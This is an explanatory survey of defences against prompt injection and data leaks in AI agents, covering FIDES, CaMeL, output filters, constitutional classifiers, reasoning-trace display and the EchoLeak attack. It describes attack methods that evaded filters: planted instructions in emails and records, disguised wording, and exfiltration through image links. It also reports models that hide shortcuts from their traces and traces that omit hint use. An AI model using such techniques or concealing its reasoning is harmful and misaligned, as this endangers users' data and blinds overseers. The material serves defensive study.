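When a tool returns both trusted and untrusted data, the software hides the untrusted parts in variables and shows the planner the rest. The planner can have a quarantined model process a variable or, if necessary, read it directly. If the planner reads an untrusted variable, the software treats the whole conversation as untrusted from then on and blocks any action that requires a trusted conversation.

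When the software combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has asked about them without being entitled to know. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are

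{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so the software won't send the reply to Marco automatically. Marco hasn't attacked anyone. The rule catches an honest mistake by the model just as well as an injection.

FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not everything its behaviour reveals. If an agent replies to an outsider only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the outsider can learn about the merger just from getting a reply. Costa and colleagues excluded this kind of leak from their guarantee because preventing it would block almost all outside communication after the agent had read something private.

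### Task completion and attacks on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these systems on a benchmark that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the benchmark's four simulated settings: office software, a bank, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. The attacks appear where an outsider's text normally would, such as in emails and files. A program then checks what changed, for example whether money moved.

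Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with the same security rules added, but without FIDES's variables.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
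| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none when the rules were in force. They emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with rules. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about the drop in task completion from 84% to 50%. Part of this drop came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

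The zero also depends on how the researchers set up and scored the test. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also excluded attacks that changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking confidential data. These choices are reasonable for a test of FIDES's rules, but a user might regard a falsified message as a successful attack.

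*ToolFence* (2026) separately tested CaMeL using Qwen3-max. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, but also cut task completion without attacks from 66.3% to 43.1%. It did less well on other benchmarks. On MCPTox, where the attacker tampers with the tools, 12.3% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38.1% against the undefended agent. These attacks probably succeeded because CaMeL's privileged model reads the tool descriptions and treats them as trusted input.

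Both designs take longer to run. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL has substantially higher overhead than lighter defences. Costa and colleagues say that they had not yet tried to make FIDES efficient, and that calls to its quarantined model add delay and use more tokens.

ToolFence itself lets the acting model read untrusted text but checks each tool call against permissions drawn from the user's request. If the user asked to pay $100 to a particular company, ToolFence permits that payment once and rejects any other recipient. It completed 64.3% of tasks and also stopped every AgentDojo attack in this test, but its developers ran the comparison. When the permissions omit a necessary step, ToolFence can refer it to another model for approval. That model could make a mistake, so this part of the design offers no firm guarantee.

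### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

A privileged model's next action sometimes depends on the contents of a document. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model pass on numbers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. Like their scheduling assistant, their shopping assistant lost no usefulness under this restriction. It bought the right product 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the undefended version. Injections in product reviews turned the undefended version away from the right product in 31.7% of cases and the restricted version in none.

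Jacob and colleagues split the work of fixing software bugs, which was a harder test because an outsider's bug report explains the problem in words.

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It passes on a category of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places, each with a file number and line numbers.
2. Software converts the file numbers into names, using a list it made beforehand.
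3. A planning model that has not seen the report writes three possible plans.
4. A quarantined judge that has seen the report returns only the number of the best plan.
5. The privileged model carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

The planted text can influence the judge's step by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

They tried this on 180 real bug reports with GPT-5.2. The undefended agent fixed 68.3% of the bugs, but 98.9% of the time it also obeyed a planted instruction to create an extra file. The restricted version never created the file but fixed only 45.0% of the bugs. The researchers attribute the drop to explanations no longer reaching the privileged model. Finding a good set of fields also took considerable testing, which a developer would have to repeat for each new kind of task.

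Most model providers now offer *structured output*, which prevents the model from generating any token that would break a format the developer specifies. Developers often use this only to make the output easy for a program to read. It protects against injections only if the format is narrow enough. If the format includes a free-text field for notes, an attacker can put a paragraph of instructions there. A field that accepts only email addresses would block that paragraph but could still contain the attacker's address, so CaMeL also checks where the address came from.

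### When one agent gives work to another

Developers increasingly split work among several agents, with a coordinator that takes the user's request and assigns tasks to specialists. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that installing CaMeL in each agent does not make the whole group secure. They switched off CaMeL's policies on where data may go, so the experiment tested only whether an attacker could add actions.

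In their example, the user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarising all job applicants. One record in the database contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent fetches the records and the coordinator has them summarised, and neither agent's privileged model reads them. The coordinator's program then puts the summary in a message asking the notification agent to contact Julie. The notification agent treats this message as a request from its own user. Its privileged model reads the whole message, including the planted instruction, and sends the extra email.

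Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction and a set of named variables. The privileged model that receives the message reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested this version, which they call multi-CaMeL, on AgentDojo adapted for groups of agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the attack success rates.

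| Model | Undefended | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers measured how much usefulness the agents lost on 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. With CaMeL in each agent, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Stronger models seem to be better at making plans that involve text they can't read.

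GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of this, which makes the loss in usefulness harder to justify. But these were fixed attacks from a well-known benchmark, and even for such attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also cite a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried. A well-trained model may be enough protection for an agent that can do little damage. If the agents can move money or read confidential files, multi-CaMeL's total loss of about 14 points with the strongest models may be worth accepting for a guarantee that doesn't depend on developers anticipating each attack.

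### Adoption in products

On May 20, 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it with an agent that handles problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An attacker submits a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and keys and publish the contents as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then marks the conversation as private, and either blocks the public comment or asks a person to approve it.

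By default, the toolkit also hides untrusted text from the main model and has a quarantined model process it. Running a second model adds cost, but it can save money on long documents because the main model no longer reads them. Developers can turn off this feature and rely on the labels alone.

The labels protect users only if developers apply them correctly. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public, which is the most dangerous default. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this. Labels can also be too restrictive. Once the agent reads one untrusted report, everything it does for the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer removes the report from the conversation.

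Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental labels to Copilot CLI, a coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Users have to switch the feature on, and it does not yet cover every tool. GitHub's server labels material from public repositories (collections of code) as untrusted and material from private ones as trusted. This rule is convenient, but a private repository can also contain an injection, for example in a customer's complaint or in code copied from elsewhere.

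### What an attacker can still change

For the agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, a fixed plan stops a tampered calendar entry from adding a second recipient or deleting the inbox. The entry can still make the email say that the user is resigning, or ask the boss to approve a payment, and the email will come from the user's real address. Confidentiality rules don't prevent this, since the boss is allowed to see the calendar. If the boss has an assistant that reads email, the altered message can attack that assistant too.

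A stricter rule could require the body of the email to come from trusted sources. The agent could then no longer send anyone a summary of what an outsider wrote, and such summaries are a large part of what people want from an email assistant.

An attacker can also influence which of the actions allowed by the plan the agent takes. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a bank password if it sees a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so FIDES's planner judged by the amounts, decided a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. Costa and colleagues count this as a success that broke no rules. But the amounts counted as trusted only because none of the benchmark's attacks altered them. Someone able to cause a large transaction could have deliberately triggered the password change.

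Finally, text written by an attacker can still reach the user. In Willison's design, the controller displays the quarantined model's summary unchanged, so an attacker who controls that model can write anything in it. FIDES's rules, as tested, apply before tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. A false summary therefore gets through, and an image that leaks data could too, unless the software that displays the reply blocks the image.

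Blocking links and images does not completely prevent data from leaking this way, because the user can be tricked into sending it. Willison imagines a summary that includes private data in scrambled form and tells the user to paste it into a website to get a funny picture of a monkey. In this case the privileged model works as intended and no tool sends the data. Willison is generally sceptical of using models to detect attacks, but he thinks one might be useful here to warn the user.

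### Can a general-purpose agent accept these limits?

Many people want an assistant that can do whatever they ask, including things nobody planned for. Some requests require the assistant to read something before deciding what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of asking an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent can't plan the work without reading the list, so anyone else who can add to the list can control what the agent does.

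How often this happens depends on the product. The percentages below come from Costa and colleagues, who sorted AgentDojo's tasks by what the planner needs to know.

| What the task requires | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passing data along without processing it | 26 |
| Having a quarantined model process the data | 51 |
| Letting the planner react to the data | 20 |

About four-fifths of AgentDojo's tasks could in principle run under strict separation. The planner needs to react to what it finds in 7 of the 16 banking tasks, but in only 2 of the 40 office tasks. The tasks are also short and well defined, so these figures are weak evidence about an agent that works on a large program for hours.

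In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose for coding agents, the privileged model never reads other people's code or documentation. It receives only a formal list of available functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. Programmers rely heavily on explanations and examples, and an agent without them would be much less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current models can be reliably safe, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

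FIDES is a compromise in which the limits depend on the request. The agent works freely as long as it doesn't need to read untrusted text. If it has to open a variable that holds such text, the software blocks risky actions from then on or asks the user about them. The guarantee therefore holds for requests that don't require opening a variable, and the others depend on the user's judgement.

Better models will reduce the losses from clumsy planning, but they can't remove a conflict in the request itself. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is designed to fail these tasks because it can't distinguish a bill the user wants to pay from one an attacker has planted. The user can resolve this by naming the payee and the largest acceptable amount in the request, so that software can enforce both regardless of what is in the file.

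## Delaying, filtering, hiding and withdrawing generated text, 2023–2026

Splitting an assistant into two models limits what an attacker can make it do, but the user may still read text that the attacker has influenced. A company can check that text with an *output filter*, a rule or classifier that examines generated text before, during or after delivery.

Most chat products *stream* a completion, showing it piece by piece while the model is still generating it. Users see the first words sooner, but a filter has to check an unfinished answer or wait for more text. OpenAI's *Streaming responses* warns developers that partial completions may be harder to evaluate.

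### When a filter can act

Suppose a model generates 400 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and the text becomes harmful at token 121. A filter checks the text after every 50 tokens, takes half a second per check, and detects the harmful text the first time a check includes any of it.

If the software holds back the whole answer, the user waits 8 seconds for the model to finish and another half second for one check. The user sees no harmful text, but harmless answers take just as long to appear.

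The software can instead hold back one chunk at a time, so the first 50 tokens appear after 1.5 seconds. The third chunk, tokens 101 to 150, fails its check, so the user sees only the first 100 tokens.

If the filter runs alongside the stream, the user sees each token immediately. The check that includes the harmful text starts at token 150 and finishes half a second later, when the model has reached token 175. The number of harmful tokens on the screen is

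30 (before the check starts) + 50 × 0.5 (during the check) = 55.

Finally, the software can display the whole answer, check it afterwards and delete it. All 280 harmful tokens then appear on the screen.

| When the filter acts | First text appears | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole answer, before display | After 8.5 seconds | 0 |
| On held-back chunks | After 1.5 seconds | 0 |
| Alongside the stream | Almost at once | 55 |
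| On the whole answer, after display | Almost at once | 280, deleted after 8.5 seconds |

A faster filter reduces exposure only to text that appears after a check begins. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check text. At 100 milliseconds, the user would still see 35 harmful tokens, 30 of them before the check begins.

The zero for held-back chunks depends on when the filter is assumed to detect the problem. If the filter needs more context and detects the problem only at token 200, the software has already released tokens 121 to 150. The same filter would let 105 harmful tokens through if it ran alongside the stream.

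Users may not have read all the text on their screen. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a person starting from the top would need more than 20 seconds to reach token 121. Deleting the answer after 8.5 seconds could therefore work quite well, provided the user doesn't skim ahead or take a screenshot. Stopping the stream without deleting anything leaves the 55 harmful tokens on the screen. Neither measure helps when the output goes to a program, which can act on the text as soon as it arrives.

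In 2023, Kevin Roose watched Bing Chat write a list of destructive acts before the message disappeared and a generic error replaced it. The deletion came too late to hide the text, because he had already read enough to describe it in the *New York Times*.

### The modes that cloud services offer

According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the company's Azure cloud service by default holds back chunks of a model's output until the filter has approved them. Developers can instead choose an "asynchronous" filter, which runs alongside the stream. Microsoft then promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens in English, so a user could see most of the harmful part of the 400-token answer before the warning.

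Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster mode for products such as internal programming tools. It strongly advises developers who use the faster mode to act on Azure's late warnings, for example by removing text from the user's screen, which only the developer's own software can do.

The delay can also have legal consequences. Microsoft normally offers customers some protection against copyright claims, but text that the filter flags late might not qualify. In the company's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song, and the copyright warning covers 991 characters that Azure has already sent.

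When Microsoft (2023) introduced this mode, it required customers to apply for approval, because users might see harmful text that the default would have blocked. Microsoft has since dropped that requirement, and every customer can now switch the mode on. OpenAI similarly replaced its review of whole applications with a setting that developers choose for themselves.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers the same choice and also checks text before displaying it by default, according to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Its faster mode cannot mask sensitive information such as phone numbers, because it displays text before checking it. For AWS's agents, *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters, which is shorter than most sentences. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks of text.

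By contrast, when a developer turns on streaming with output checks in NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit, the default is to send each chunk to the user before the filter checks it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If the filter then flags a chunk, the stream stops with an error message, but the user already has the text. Developers can change one setting so that the filter checks each chunk first. With the default chunk size of 200 tokens, a model generating 50 tokens a second would then keep the user waiting 4 seconds, plus the time for the check.

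NVIDIA's filter also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk in each check, so it can evaluate a sentence that spans two chunks. This improves detection, but the filter can't withdraw the first part of the sentence, which the user has already received in either mode.

When developers request OpenAI's moderation scores with a streamed answer, they get the scores only after the model has finished. They can therefore use the scores to hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, or to delete it after users have seen it, but they need another filter to stop an answer halfway.

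### Training a filter on unfinished answers

Developers have often taken a classifier trained on complete answers and run it repeatedly on partial ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works and built an alternative called a streaming content monitor.

They needed examples that showed where in an answer the harm was, so they collected 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers and had a language model label each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, they then marked nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful, but not function words such as "of". This method is crude, since it marks every noun in a harmful sentence, but they found it more reliable than asking a strong model to pick out the harmful words.

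The monitor learns to score each token and, during training, the answer as a whole. Training also links the two scores, so that a harmful answer should contain at least one harmful token. In use, the monitor stops the answer once it has flagged *k* tokens. Raising *k* increased precision (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but reduced recall (the share of harmful answers it caught) from about 99% to 91%.

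The table compares classifiers with 7 billion parameters.

| Classifier | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reading whole answers | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary, reading partial answers | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Streaming content monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% |

The ordinary classifier did badly on partial answers, probably because it was responding to the subject of the conversation instead of the content of the answer. About 37% of the harmless answers in the data were replies to harmful prompts, and many of these were presumably refusals. A classifier that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would have caught 98.8% of the harmful answers and stopped 37.5% of the harmless ones, and the ordinary classifier's results were very close to these.

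The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it stopped an answer after reading 18% of it, or 72 tokens for a harmful answer of 400 tokens.

But 44% of the answers in this dataset were harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that performed equally well would catch 97 of the 100 harmful answers in every 100,000. It would also interrupt about 2,300 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten interruptions would be mistakes.

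*NExT-Guard* (2026) presents a streaming filter that needs no token-by-token labels. It counts an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers at any point. This is the right way to score a filter that ends the answer, but the filter then has many chances to wrongly flag a long harmless answer.

### Filters with three labels

Alibaba's Qwen team built two versions of a filter, one that classifies whole answers and a streaming version that classifies each token as the model generates it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the streaming version's loss of accuracy as modest. Both versions have a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. A developer can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

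The choice of mode changes the measured quality of the filter considerably. The Qwen team used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

On one set of user prompts, the largest whole-answer version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, because the people who labelled the two sets had different standards for what counts as harmful. A developer choosing a filter by its published score should therefore check whether the definition of harm behind it suits the product, since a joke that is fine in a writing assistant may be unacceptable in a children's game.

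### Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous knowledge

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules. The version it reported in 2025 increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real queries.

That version used one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. Attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through a long piece of code, so that the first classifier missed it. They also had the model replace chemical names with harmless words, so that the answer looked innocent to the second classifier, which had not seen the question.

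Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the question, in batches of tokens while the model is writing. This made the attacks harder but cost 50% more than the previous system. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads the internal activity the model produces anyway. At token *t* the probe calculates

score = w · aₜ + b,

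where aₜ is a list of numbers describing that activity and *w* and *b* are learned from examples. For a medium-sized model this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

Streaming complicated the probe's training because two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them becomes dangerous. If the training labels describe whole answers, the probe learns to score the shared paragraph as partly harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens the probe rated most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

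In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The software then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table gives the costs and results of the four systems. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

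| System | Computing cost, previous system = 100 | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, is low enough for a popular product. The researchers measured this rate by recording what the system would have refused during a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

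The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered about 3.7 serious attacks, so finding only one could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the organised test found attacks on the third system that worked on every target question, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

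The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded attacks and counted an attack as a failure if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. An answer stopped at its last line would count as a success for the filter, though the user might have read nearly all of it. The researchers acknowledge that this may make attacks look less successful than they are.

Evading the filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but its score fell to 32.3% when the questions were wrapped in one attack technique and 49% with another. An attacker who gets instructions past the filter may therefore get bad ones, though the gap between the two scores suggests that a better technique could reduce accuracy less.

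### Filtering for a known secret

Filtering is much easier when the developer knows exactly which words must not appear. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, into the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model attacked the chatbot with ten messages per round, kept the most successful and rewrote them for the next round.

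A leaked secret scored 0.30, and the bot's name or phrases from its instructions scored less. The researchers ran each defence until a reply scored at least 0.90 or 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Round in which it failed |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal credentials | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
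| Placing security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Did not fail |
| All of the above together | Did not fail |

The output filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. In further tests, the two set-ups with the filter leaked nothing. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks in these tests, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. An attacker can persuade a model that revealing a password is part of a compliance audit, but that doesn't affect the filter, which only compares strings.

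The experiment also shows that a short test can be misleading. With security rules at both ends of the instructions, only trivial leaks occurred in the first 25 rounds.

Most of the researchers work at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools by name. The company would gain business if people followed the researchers' warning to keep untested systems internal. The paper describes its design clearly enough for others to repeat it, which matters more than the commercial motive, but the main result needs two qualifications.

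Without the output filter, all the other defences combined let 23 of 5,000 attacks leak something, but the worst scored only 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so this combination did not leak any of the secrets in recognisable form either. It leaked fragments of the instructions or the bot's name, a much smaller failure than the paper's summary suggests.

Second, the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches. If the model had spelled out a password with a space after each letter, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Anthropic's testers had used this kind of disguise, so a determined attacker would probably find it. A score of zero on this test therefore doesn't establish that no secret got out.

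Blocking a reply can itself reveal information. An attacker could ask the chatbot to repeat a guessed code, and a blocked reply would suggest that the guess was right. If the filter also blocks replies that contain only part of the code, the attacker might work it out a few characters at a time.

The result extends reasonably well to other fixed strings, such as account numbers or a list of customers' email addresses, as long as the product never needs to show them. It doesn't extend to insults, dangerous advice or an invented refund policy, because nobody can list in advance all the sentences to block. Google had met the same limit with Smart Reply's word lists. For passwords, Deep and colleagues recommend a simpler solution, which is to keep them out of the prompt so the model can't leak them, and let ordinary software use them when needed.

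### Why OpenAI hid reasoning traces and DeepSeek showed them

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long *reasoning trace*, text that works through a problem, before its final answer. Users saw a model-written summary of the trace, but not the trace itself.

OpenAI explained its decision to hide the trace from users in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). It wanted to be able to read the trace for signs that the model was, for example, trying to manipulate the user. This required the model to be free to write what it was "thinking", so OpenAI did not want to train the trace to follow its content rules. It also did not want to show users a trace without that training. Its other reasons were user experience and competitive advantage. Rivals could have used the traces to train their own models.

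The Chinese company DeepSeek instead displayed the full trace of R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, in its chat app. DeepSeek had much less reason to hide the trace, because it allowed others to train on the model's output and had published the model for anyone to download. Anyone running their own copy could read the traces regardless of what the app displayed.

Researchers soon found that a reasoning trace can be unsafe even when the final answer is safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) concluded that R1's traces raised greater safety concerns than its final answers. A model may explain how something dangerous works while deciding whether to help, and then refuse. If the app shows the trace, the user can read the explanation despite the refusal. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green et al., 2025) found that the traces of models acting as personal assistants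 often contained users' private data, even when the answer did not need it.

Visible traces can also help attackers by giving them examples of a model's reasoning to imitate. In *H-CoT* (2025), Kuo and colleagues imitated the passages in which models reason about whether a request is safe, and added these imitations to their prompts. In their tests, the refusal rate of OpenAI's reasoning models fell from 98% to below 2%. Ye and colleagues' injections also imitated a model's reasoning.

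A developer who shows traces should therefore filter them as well as the answers, but most filters were trained on polished replies. The Qwen team tested several filters on hand-labelled output from reasoning models. WildGuard, an earlier filter, had an F1 score of 84.4 on a set of ordinary answers but only 71.4 on the reasoning models' output. The largest version of Qwen's own filter scored 86.6 on the ordinary answers and 84.0 on the reasoning models' output. Traces are long and informal, and a model often mentions an idea only to reject it, which a filter can easily misclassify as advice.

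Hiding the whole reasoning trace is simpler but still depends on the software working correctly. *Sensitive Content Stream Filter*, from the website system Drupal, documents a plug-in that removes everything between two text markers from the stream. The plug-in passes on any text before the first marker, so if a model omits that marker, the reader presumably sees the reasoning.

There is a good case for showing traces. A user who reads that the model has taken "next Friday" to mean the wrong date can correct it at once, whereas the final answer may not reveal the mistake. Researchers outside the company can also use traces to study how the model behaves. But traces are not a full record of what the model does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this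 in its trace only 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time.

A company that displays reasoning traces has a reason to make them presentable. The Qwen team did this in one experiment by training a small model with a reward that penalized unsafe traces as much as unsafe answers. When safety was the only goal, the model learned to refuse about 95% of the time. When the team added a reward for helpfulness, the model refused about 6% of the time, and a separate classifier rated 97% of its responses safe.

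Such training may make traces fit for display but less useful as a warning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, gives an example of why the company does not penalise what its models write in their traces. When a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the trace, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Showing users a separate summary avoids the conflict, because the company can train and filter the summary while leaving the trace alone, but users then have to trust that the summary leaves out nothing important.

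### Taking open-ended chat away from some users

Some companies decided that filters did not make open-ended conversation safe enough for certain users. Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them designed by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked to one of its chatbots for months. Other families sued later.

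On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Microsoft had also capped the length of Bing Chat conversations, but its caps applied to all users and it loosened them over time.

Character.AI then introduced Stories, in which teenagers pick characters and a genre and guide the plot through choices. This format restricts what the user can say more than what the model can write. It makes long private conversations about the user's own life, which the lawsuits blamed for the harm, much less likely. An output filter that judges one message at a time is badly suited to preventing that harm, because each reply that feeds an unhealthy attachment may look harmless.

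In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant. Meta and Character.AI therefore both had to identify which users were teenagers. Character.AI combined its own age-estimation software with checks by an outside company. Errors can leave a child in open-ended chat or make an adult prove their age to keep using the product.

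It is hard to establish whether Character.AI's ban protected anyone. A fall in the number of minors chatting on the site would show that the restriction worked technically, but some of them may have moved to general chatbots or services with fewer safeguards. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across products to measure the effect on their wellbeing.

There is better evidence that withdrawal can itself be painful. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and De Freitas and colleagues (2024) studied users' reactions in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else and described the change as a loss to mourn. Those users were adults and could still chat, so they are only loosely comparable to teenagers who lost chat altogether. Still, the findings support Character.AI's decision to reduce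 the hours gradually before ending the chats.

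## Data leaks through links and images in connected assistants, 2025–2026

Companies filter and hide model output mainly to protect the person reading it. By 2025 many assistants could also search their users' mail, files and calendars, and a reply that looked harmless could leak some of that data to an outsider.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three conditions an attacker needs to steal a user's private data: the system must have access to the data, read untrusted text, and be able to send data out. If any one is missing, an instruction planted in the text may still make the system give false answers or delete files, but it can't send the private data to the attacker.

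The three conditions can come from different products. Many assistants support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, so a user can combine a tool that reads private files with one that reads web pages. GitHub's own connector supplied all three by itself, because it could read problem reports that anyone may file, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them.

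Developers can easily overlook how data can leak, because an assistant may have no tool for sending anything. According to Willison, loading an image or offering a link is enough, since the web address can contain the data, as in the image attacks of 2023. He lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

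Restricting links and images is the least disruptive fix, because an email assistant that can't read the user's mail, or mail from strangers, isn't much use. But the model is still just as likely to follow planted instructions, so an attacker who finds another way to get data out can reuse the rest of the attack.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adding the results to the prompt. In January 2025 Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this to steal company data with one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

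The email could sit unopened in the victim's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it while answering another question. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but it retrieved their email for questions on various topics. Microsoft ran a classifier to keep injections away from the model. The researchers evaded it by wording their injection as ordinary instructions to an employee.

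The planted text contained an instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's prompt, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company stored. The prompt could contain the earlier conversation, the names of the user and the organisation, and anything Copilot had retrieved with the user's permissions. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. The data-flow rules of systems such as FIDES are designed to prevent such violations.

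*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot had no tool for sending email. The data therefore had to leave through the displayed reply, where Microsoft had put two safeguards.

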